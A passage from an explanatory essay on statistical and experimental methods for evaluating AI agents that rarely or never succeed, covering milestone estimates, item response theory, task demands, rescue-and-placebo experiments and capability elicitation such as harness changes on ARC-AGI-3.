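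Long tasks have too many correct solutions for this method to work well. If a reference solution has 50 actions and the model chooses each one half the time, the probability of the whole solution is about 1 in 10^15. The model may still complete the task every time if its other choices work equally well.

### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate an agent's success rate on a task from its partial progress. They divided the task into ordered milestones and started the agent several times at each stage, with the earlier milestones already complete. If the agent can finish only by passing every milestone in order, its chance of completing the task is the product of its success rates at each stage, as with step accuracies.

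The method takes much less effort when success is rare. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, and so completes the task once in 10,000 runs. A hundred complete runs would have only a 1% chance of including a success. A hundred runs at each stage would produce about ten successes per stage, and the product of the four success rates would usually be within a factor of two or so of the true rate.

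The method can also produce a bound when the agent never passes any stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the DeepMind study, a task called "Implement paper" with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The study put the chance of completing the task in one run below 1 in 2,700.

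The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior (a distribution describing what the evaluator believes before the runs) and updates it with the results. The study used a uniform prior for each stage, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After ten failures, the average of the updated distribution is 1/12, and there is a 97.5% probability that the stage's success rate is below 28%. The study treated the four stages' success rates as independent and calculated a 97.5% probability that their product is below about 1 in 2,700.

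Multiplying the four separate upper limits would give a looser bound of 1 in 150, because it assumes that all four rates are at their limits at once. Other assumptions change the bound even more for the same forty failures.

| How the forty failures are combined | 97.5% upper limit for one complete run |
|---|---|
| One shared factor decides success at every stage, uniform prior | 1 in 12 |
| Independent stages, uniform priors | 1 in 2,700 |
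| Independent stages, confidence bound without a prior | 1 in 16,600 |
| Independent stages, Jeffreys priors (which favour rates near 0% and 100%) | About 1 in 30,000 |

The result in the first row depends heavily on the assumption that the stages are independent. Suppose an agent finds a workable approach in a share r of its runs and passes every stage in those runs, but passes none in the rest. From a prepared state, it passes each stage with probability r, so the milestone method estimates its success rate as r⁴, when the true rate is r. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage example. If the agent works this way, the forty failures are no more informative than forty failures at the whole task. Most of the difference between 1 in 12 and 1 in 2,700 comes from an assumption about how the stages are related, which the forty runs did not test.

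Uniform priors are also not entirely neutral, because the success rate they imply for the whole task depends on how many stages the evaluator divides it into. Before any runs, they imply an average success rate of 1/2 per stage, which gives 1/16 for a task with four stages and 1/1,024 for the same task divided into ten.

### Estimates compared with real success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tests the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems, and each had two to eight milestones. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o attempted each task 100 times from the start and 100 times at each milestone. For later milestones, the agent started from one of its own earlier runs that had passed the previous milestone.

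The team counted successes in two ways. Under the strict rule, an agent had to submit the correct result at every milestone, in order. Under the other, only the final answer mattered. These are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper limit | Success, strict rule | Success, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
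| Solve puzzles hidden in a series of folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, the success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, always above it. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method underestimates success because it counts only runs that follow the planned route. An agent may also succeed by doing things in a different order, skipping a stage or reaching the right answer after a wrong intermediate result.

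In two of the seven cases, the success rate was less than two percentage points above the limit, which could be chance because a rate measured over 100 runs is uncertain by several points. In other cases, such as the folder puzzles and the freon task, the gap is far too large to be chance. The ten tasks had a fixed sequence of steps, which suits the method. The bias could well be larger on open-ended work, such as debugging a large program, where there may be several good places to start.

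The estimate also depends on the starting state. In the first task in the table, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second stage from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the team started it from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The strict success rate was 1%, so the first estimate was too low and the second was too high.

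In tests for dangerous abilities, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. But the ten tasks had success rates of at least 1%, so the experiment can't show how large the bias is when the true rate is one in several thousand.

### Expert help in bits

Phuong and colleagues had another method for agents that could not pass a milestone. Whenever the agent has to act, the software samples several possible actions and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and chooses the first one that would make progress. If the expert chooses number i, the help counts as

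log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice between equally likely options. Choosing the first action on the list counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6 bits and the sixteenth as 8.1 bits. The formula comes from assuming that the action at position i is the right one with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. The evaluator estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities for all the chosen actions, so a run with 10 bits of help gives an estimate of 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

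The method works on tasks with no natural milestones and can uncover actions that the agent would rarely take on its own, but its estimates are far too low. Højmark and colleagues applied it to the same ten tasks, with 16 possible actions at each step and three runs per task. On the task of repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. On the freon task, the agent succeeded 91% of the time, judged by the final answer, but the estimate was 0.2%.

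The error comes from counting help that the agent did not need. Even if every action on the list would work, the expert's choice of the first one adds 1 bit to the total and halves the estimate. Eight such choices reduce the estimate to 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which matches the result for the doubling task. No correction to the final total can solve this problem, because enough trivial steps can give an easy task the same total as a very hard one. Adding ten trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises the total by 10 bits but hardly changes the success rate.

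The number of bits still roughly measures how much an expert intervened. To compare two agents this way, the evaluator needs the same task, the same number of possible actions and preferably the same expert, since another expert might choose differently.

### One attempt or many

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to a single run, but an agent in real use may try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. Their answers hold with 97.5% confidence and depend on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

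| After a failed attempt, the agent | Attempts with at most a 1% chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Starts again from the beginning | 169 by a simple formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every stage. At that rate, an agent that loses all its progress after each failure must succeed four times in a row, which happens about once in 16,600 tries. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and 169 attempts would produce about 15 on average. An agent that saves its work to disk is probably closer to the second case.

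The difference grows with the number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. If each failure erases all progress, the evaluator needs about 1,200 test runs with no successes. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator needs about 16 million.

These results assume that the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts. They also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a stage is no higher than when it starts that stage from the prepared state. An agent that learns from its failures would break this second assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that one can't check this assumption with the stage tests.

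### Item response theory

Psychologists and education researchers face a similar problem when people take tests of different difficulty. Item response theory, their standard method, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. In a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a test-taker answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

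Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a test-taker three units below the difficulty succeeds about 5% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, that falls to 0.25%. The log-odds of success are a(θ − b), so equal gains in ability have equal effects on the log-odds, even near the floor.

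Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate ability, chooses the value that makes the observed results most probable. If a model gets every item wrong, this method gives no finite estimate, because a lower ability always fits the results better. For example, on ten items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of −2 has a 28% chance of failing all ten. That chance rises to 83% at −4 and 98% at −6.

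Chapman (2022), in *Expected a posteriori scoring in PROMIS®*, explains the same problem for health questionnaires. Patients who say they "never" felt totally drained in the past week may have been slightly tired, not tired at all or unusually energetic. If the software only searches for scores between −4 and 4, the most likely score for such an extreme answer is the end of the range, and a wider range would give a more extreme score.

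The questionnaire's designers solve this with a prior. They assume that people's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, combine this assumption with the answers, and report the average of the resulting distribution. Very low scores fit the answers well but are unlikely in the population, so the average is finite.

When a model fails every item, much of this estimate comes from the prior. For the same ten failed items, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes −1.6 the most probable ability, which corresponds to a success rate of about 16% on such items. A standard deviation of 2 makes it −2.6, which corresponds to about 7%.

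Easier items are a better remedy because they add information about the model. Suppose the model also attempts four items with a difficulty of −3 and gets two right. Even without a prior, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is now about −3.3, and its predicted success rate on the ten harder items is about 3%.

That prediction requires knowing how difficult the items are, which has to be estimated from other models' results. An item that every model fails has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, for the same reason that a model with no successes has no finite ability estimate. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used results from 1,000 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Estimated abilities ranged from about −2 to 3 and difficulties from −5 to 7, so even the weakest model had some questions that were easy for it.

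Studies of agents often include fewer than twenty models. Running the same model many times reduces the noise in its results, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that it does not add another test-taker. They suggest using answer probabilities from models that provide them and right-or-wrong results from the rest. In their simulations, adding models with answer probabilities improved the difficulty estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. The simulations assumed that both kinds of result measure the same thing, but when Takayama and Shimizu combined real data from two leaderboards, the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two protocols.

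Evaluators can also compare models that attempted different items, as long as the sets overlap. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) required at least two items per system and three systems per item in its experiments. The paper warns that the estimates may still be biased if results are not missing at random, for example if evaluators skipped the hard tasks for weak models.

The steps of a single task usually can't serve as separate items, so it is safer to treat whole tasks as items. The standard statistical model assumes that once we know a language model's ability, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that two items can break this assumption by depending on another shared factor, even if the language model has no memory of one when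 it attempts the other. In a workflow the problem is more direct, because a language model that fails step 4 may be unable to attempt step 5.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Adaptive tests use these estimates to choose the next item. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a test that starts with a prior for the model's ability and picks the item that should be most informative. After each result, the test updates its estimate of ability and picks another item, until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

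In the logistic model, a task provides a²P(1 − P) of information, where P is the model's chance of success, and this is greatest when P is 50%. A task that the model completes 1% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information, and a task it can never complete provides none. An adaptive test would therefore follow a failed eight-operation workflow with a shorter one, and would settle at the length where the model succeeds about half the time.

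This avoids the floor only if the collection contains tasks that are easy enough. Anand and colleagues used a four-operation workflow, but a model that can't properly start an eight-operation workflow might need a task with one or two operations.

The easier tasks must also measure the same ability as the hard ones. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 between models' abilities in science and maths subjects and their abilities in other subjects. Yet about 22% of the top 50 models for science and maths were not in the top 50 by overall score. If two halves of one multiple-choice test can differ this much, success at short lookups may not reliably predict success in a long purchasing task.

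### The steps that remain

Partial progress shows that an agent can do the steps it has done, but not that it can do the rest. Suppose the pump agent finds the cheapest supplier in every run but never enters an order. Its progress score is the same whether it needs one small correction to succeed or cannot use the database at all.

A high progress score can still leave the chance of success very uncertain. Suppose an agent passes the first three of four milestones in all ten runs but fails the last one every time. With the same uniform priors and independence as before, the 97.5% upper limit on its success rate is about 22%, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the agent that failed every milestone. The true rate could still be zero, because the agent has never passed the last milestone.

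*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a system can do, and notes that it is often unclear how well an ability carries over to another context. An agent's success at filling in a practice form, for example, does not show that it can place the order. The most direct way to test that is to start the agent many times from the point where only the order remains. One verified success would show that the last step is possible, though perhaps only from a state that the agent would not have reached by itself.

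## Changing one thing to find the cause of failure

Suppose the pump agent never completes its task when it starts from the beginning, but places the right order in eight of ten runs when an evaluator has already chosen the cheapest supplier for it. The model, tools and grader are the same in both tests, so the part the evaluator removed is causing the failures. The agent may be unable to compare prices, or reading three price lists may fill its context window before it can place an order.

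An evaluator can test for the cause of failure by removing one suspected obstacle and nothing else, then comparing the results with control runs in which the obstacle remains. Transcripts can suggest an obstacle, but removing it may make no detectable difference, as with Nguyen's altered inputs.

### Task demands

Infants aged six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. They would all score zero on a test of word comprehension that required speech. Developmental psychologists call a requirement like this, which is unrelated to the ability being tested, a task demand.

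Hu and Frank applied this idea to language models in 2024. They distinguish a task's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the model must also understand a story. They predicted that extra demands would hurt weak models most, so the "demand gap", the difference in performance between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability, should shrink as models improve.

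They made two comparisons, each with two abilities:

| Higher demand | Lower demand | Abilities tested |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of a few given answers | Continuing patterns of digits; resisting a tempting wrong answer |
| Answer a question about a text | Read the probabilities the model gives to the text itself | Predicting the last word of a passage; telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones |

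In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The model had to write the right answer in the high-demand test, but in the low-demand test it only had to give "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3".

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gap between low-demand and high-demand tests was significantly larger for smaller models on every ability except resisting tempting answers, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia family was a partial exception, since its gaps hardly changed with size in several tests. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training. Both abilities appeared earlier on the low-demand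 tests.

Comparing writing with choosing is less reliable near the floor. A model without the tested ability gets half of all two-way choices right by guessing, but it will rarely write the right price by chance. If it writes the right answer 0.5% of the time and chooses it 50% of the time, the gap is 5.3 in log-odds, the scale Hu and Frank used, even though the model has no hidden ability. The grammar test is fairer because guessing gives 50% with either method.

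### Evidence from newer models

Later studies mostly confirm the gap for small models, but in large ones it can reverse. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities than when they asked the models about the sentences, while the opposite was true of larger models.

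Both methods gave high accuracy, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Asking a model may therefore draw on partly different knowledge rather than just add a demand to the same test.

Measuring a model by the probabilities it assigns to sentences can also understate its ability. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. If Mary gave her teacher one book, gave her friend another and gave nobody anything else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance, while small models did badly when asked to judge the sentences. However, the largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly 95.3% of the time when shown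 both sentences, well above its accuracy by probability.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without a reason in the preceding text, so both sentences are unlikely, which makes their probabilities harder to compare. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, which made the sentences even stranger. Accuracy fell more when comparing probabilities than when asking the model to choose between the two sentences. The number of cases in which choosing was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

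Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models infer from "the movie is good" that it is not excellent, and found that asking usually worked better even with small models. But the two methods differed in more than their demands on the model. The expected sentence contained an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its probability. The published two-way prompts also list that sentence first, so a model that always answered "1" would get a perfect score. Pasternak and Song and colleagues presented their two-way choices in both orders to prevent this.

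Recent chatbots still do better at choosing an answer than at writing one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), multiple-choice scores were about 11 points higher than free-response scores for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points higher for the weaker GPT-4o mini. Guessing may explain part of the difference between the two models, since a weaker model has more questions to guess on. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. On average, they picked the right answer from ten options 67% of the time but wrote it only 26% of the time, and larger size did not close the gap.

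### Failures before the ability is needed

An agent can fail a long task before it has a chance to use the ability under test. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) call getting that chance "exposure". They studied security agents in simulated computer networks, after verifying that each task had a valid solution.

The main task tests whether an agent can use information it found earlier. The agent must find a value generated for that run, carry out 2, 8 or 20 required actions, and then use the value again to get the final result. Exposure means that the value has appeared in something the agent received, such as the output of a command.

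Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. Flash might therefore seem bad at remembering or reusing information. But it saw the value in only 6 runs, and it completed 5 of those:

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success after exposure) = 6/15 × 5/6 = 5/15

In nine of the ten failures, the agent never had the value it was supposed to reuse. The other factor remains uncertain because five successes in six runs are consistent with a true success rate from 36% to almost 100%.

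For the same reason, a zero rules out less when few runs reach exposure. Suppose an agent fails all of 100 runs but reaches exposure in only eight. The 95% upper bound on its end-to-end success rate is 3%, but the bound on its success rate after exposure is 31%, because only those eight runs tested the ability. If no run reaches exposure, the zero gives no information about the ability. In another task, Shao and colleagues wanted to compare how agents react when a step gives an unclear result twice, but none of the 20 runs reached the second unclear result.

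A third task shows how easily failure on a longer test can be mistaken for poor memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a secret and use it later. It completed four of five runs of a short version but only two of five runs of a long one. It found the secret in all five long runs, but in three it failed at an extra search that was only in the long version. In the other two, it used the secret correctly.

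### Rescue and placebo messages

Exposure analysis shows where runs fail but not why. Shao and colleagues first suspected that the agent forgot the value, so they supplied it again just before the agent needed it. In each of five pairs of runs, one run received this reminder and the other received an uninformative message. Both runs reached the message in only two pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded. The test provided little evidence about memory because so many runs had failed earlier.

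Transcripts then suggested that Flash was also held back by repeatedly trying to log in to one service when it should have been looking for information on the network's web services. The researchers wrote a rescue message explaining which services were web services and which one was for logging in. The message did not reveal the value, where it was or how to use it.

Any message, whatever its content, might distract an agent or make it reconsider its approach, so the control runs received a placebo message with the same number of lines and bytes but no useful information. A third group, the baseline, received no message. The researchers used 92 versions of the task with eight intermediate actions and ran each version once under each condition. Both messages arrived after the agent's second completed command. They fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main analysis in advance.

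Technical faults ended five of the placebo runs, leaving 87 complete pairs. In these pairs, the agent saw the value in 83 rescue runs and 57 placebo runs. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the pairs whose two runs had different outcomes. The agent saw the value only in the rescue run in 29 pairs, and only in the placebo run in 3. If the message's content made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million. No outcome of the five missing runs would change the conclusion.

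The placebo may have distracted the agent slightly. Among the 85 versions with valid results for both conditions, the agent saw the value in 62 runs with no message and 55 with the placebo. The rescue message raised exposure by about 23 percentage points compared with no message, and by 30 points compared with the placebo.

Across all three conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that saw the value succeeded. The success rate was about the same for rescue runs that saw it (86 of 88) as for runs in the other two conditions. This is evidence against selection as the explanation for the high rate. If runs that found the value without help succeeded because they were already going well, runs that needed the rescue message to find it should have failed more often.

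If both runs in every pair fail, McNemar's test can't detect an effect. Even if every pair that differs does so in the same direction, at least six such pairs are needed for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. When no run completes the task, the evaluator should therefore measure an intermediate outcome that the message is meant to change, as Shao and colleagues did with exposure.

### The same message given to a newer model

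Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same tasks, messages and limits. This time the rescue message made the agent less likely to find the value.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, rescue | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
| Saw the value, placebo | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Pairs in which only the rescue run saw it | 29 | 1 |
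| Pairs in which only the placebo run saw it | 3 | 19 |
| Completed the task, rescue | 82 of 87 (94%) | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| Completed the task, placebo | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |
| Success after exposure, all three conditions | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

The drop in exposure is statistically significant (p = 0.00004), but the drop in completed tasks is not (p = 0.08). It is unclear why the message hurt. The newer model already found the value almost every time with the placebo, so there was little room for the message to increase exposure.

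The diagnosis for the older model therefore doesn't apply to the newer one. A developer who saw only the end-to-end scores might add the old hint to the newer agent's prompt, which would probably make the agent perform worse. The newer model usually fails after it has seen the value, but that doesn't prove it forgets the value. It could instead be failing to work out how to use the value or to carry out eight actions in order. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also contribute, since a limit that suited one model may not suit another.

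The researchers learned little about the old model by supplying the value again at the step that needs it. The same experiment could be more useful with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which often fails after encountering the value. If many of these runs reach that step, the experiment would test whether memory is the obstacle.

### Testing the parts against the whole

A rescue message tests one suspicion. Evaluators who have no clear suspect can compare the whole task with its parts, or supply one ingredient at a time:

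- **Each step alone:** the pump agent compares three prices in one test and enters a given order in another.
- **Plan supplied:** the prompt lists the steps in order, and the agent carries them out. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task worked this way.
- **Correct intermediate results supplied:** the agent receives the right prices and only has to choose a supplier and place the order.
- **Memory supplied:** before each action, the agent receives an accurate record of what it has found and done.

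Success rates on the separate steps can be used to predict the success rate on the whole task. Suppose the pump agent finds the cheapest supplier in 90% of runs, enters a given order correctly in 90% and reports the right total in 95%. If the steps don't affect each other, it should complete about 77% of whole tasks, and ten failures in a row would be almost impossible. A zero would then suggest a problem that appears only when the agent combines the steps. But if it enters orders correctly only 5% of the time, the predicted success rate falls to about 4%. Ten failures in a row would then have a 65% chance, so the weak step would be enough to explain them.

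Language models can have difficulty combining even very simple steps, such as adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found a clear gap between models' performance on the individual steps and on the combination. The gap was smaller for larger models.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed this kind of prediction further to find out whether models fully use their abilities when a task has several parts. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements would reduce the typical error to about 3%.

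The researchers tested how well a model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated the whole task. For each set of blocks, the simulation added one of the recorded errors to each true height, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and noted their real combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations shows how well the model should do if it measures as carefully in the whole task as it did in the separate test.

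The researchers compared this prediction with the model's actual result and with the result of choosing at random:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the predicted average is 17 cm and the model achieves 16 cm, the model scores 0.5. A score of 1 means it did as well as its separate abilities allow, even if its towers were not the best possible.

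The other three tasks used blocks to build two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knew the heights and only had to name an arrangement. In another, it also had to build the towers, while some actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text appeared. The last task combined everything, including the measuring. To make their predictions, the researchers separately tested how well models could list the possible arrangements, calculate tower heights, pick the best arrangement and build one they were given.

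Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of the predictions on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Long inputs did not explain this drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below the prediction. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

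A model may therefore fail a whole task because it puts too little effort into a step it can do well. This explanation depends on the model understanding how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood this, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

The study provides less evidence about agents that never finish, because the researchers left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, and models that did not understand a task. Tower height also varies even among poor attempts, so it has no floor like that of an all-or-nothing score. An evaluator who applies this method to a score of zero should count unfinished runs as failures and predict the success rate.

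Sometimes removing one obstacle has no effect because another remains. Suppose the pump agent's account can't write to the database and the grader rejects prices with commas. Fixing only one of these faults leaves the score at zero. An evaluator can fix both, check that successes appear, and then restore one fault at a time.

| Result | Likely implication | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| One step almost always fails on its own | That step is enough to explain the zero | The test of that step has a fault |
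| Every step works alone, but the whole fails | The agent has trouble combining steps, keeping track or making enough effort | The separate tests were easier than the same steps in the whole task |
| Success appears when the plan is supplied | The agent had trouble planning | The plan gives away other answers |
| Success appears when correct intermediate results are supplied | Earlier steps produced errors or used up the agent's limits | The results make the remaining steps unusually easy |
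| Success appears when memory is supplied | The agent lost track of earlier results | The record also tells it what to do next |
| Rescue raises exposure, and most exposed runs succeed | The main obstacle comes before the ability under test | The message reveals too much |
| Exposure is common, but success after it is rare | The main obstacle comes later | The task or grader has a fault at a later stage |
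| No single change helps | The suspected obstacles are not the cause | Two or more obstacles are present together |

### Help that does the task for the model

An agent's success with help may be partly due to the help. If the evaluator tells the pump agent to order from the second supplier, a correct order no longer shows that the agent can compare prices. The rescue message must leave the ability under test entirely to the agent. The evaluator could instead tell the agent where the price lists are, since it would still have to compare the prices itself.

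Choosing from given answers raises the same problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether it can produce them. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of whether models can write historically plausible answers, provides an example. The researchers asked each model to choose between each of its own low-scoring answers and the correct answer. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers, even though they had failed to write the correct ones.

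Hu and Frank reply that both kinds of test draw on the same probabilities, and that writing an answer adds obstacles such as how the software picks each token. This is a good reason to treat a correct choice as evidence of some knowledge. But to write the answer, a model must give it a higher probability than anything else it could write, not just higher than the wrong answers the evaluator listed, and a user who needs a written answer needs the model to do that.

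*Inside-Out* (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge answers from a model's internal activity. For 9% of questions, the classifier rated the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. The model's internal activity evidently contained useful information about those answers. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples how to use that information, so its success can't be credited to the model.

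One safeguard against giving too much help is to remove the information that the task is supposed to depend on. Pasternak deleted the context that made one sentence better than the other, and the larger models still chose the expected sentence slightly more often than chance. The sentences themselves therefore contained a clue, though it was too small to explain the main results. An evaluator can similarly test a rescue message by giving it to a simple program that lacks the ability being tested. If the program succeeds, the message provides too much help.

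Another safeguard is to check performance on steps that the help doesn't affect. After the rescue message, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had to find the value, carry out eight actions and use the value correctly, so its high success rate on those steps reflects its own ability. Its unaided success rate is still the right guide for anyone using the agent without the message. Shao and colleagues therefore report both success after exposure and end-to-end success, which counts runs where the agent never saw the value as failures.

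## Elicitation, and evidence that a model cannot do a task

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one puzzle game in the benchmark. When the company changed two settings in the software around its model GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved all six levels. Until then, the leaderboard looked like good evidence that current models could not play the game.

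Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and a claim that a model cannot do a task is only as strong as the elicitation behind it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer a working definition in which a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. They add that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an undiscovered prompt may work better.

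### From better prompts to fine-tuning

The easiest method is to improve the prompt. Evaluators can explain the answer format, suggest breaking the task into parts, or add worked examples. Small details can matter. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

A better scaffold changes what the model can do and what it can see. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists options such as a command line, internet access, and several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. Evaluators can also let the model write more reasoning before it acts, or generate several answers and pick one. If they pick by checking against the correct answer, they are measuring pass@k, not what a user without the answer would get.

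The strongest elicitation methods fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters. The model can learn to imitate demonstrations of the task through supervised fine-tuning, or learn from its own successful attempts through reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning may also give the model an ability it didn't have before.

The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computation. That range is too broad to predict how much a particular method will raise a particular score, and a model that scores zero may not improve at all.

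Elicitation can also produce false gains. Suppose a model solves 5% of tasks whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 20 tasks. The best prompt has a 98% chance of scoring at least 15% by luck. The Institute's checklist therefore includes a fixed baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaks between the data used to develop a method and the data used to test it. Its researchers also report methods that failed, which saves colleagues from repeating the work and provides the evidence that any claim of incapacity must rest on.

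### What a scaffold was worth on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The score is based on the number of actions the agent takes relative to a human baseline, not just the share of games completed.

OpenAI looked into the benchmark because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

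OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes.

The organisation that runs the benchmark has since tested a newer OpenAI model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores on games that are not public:

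| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

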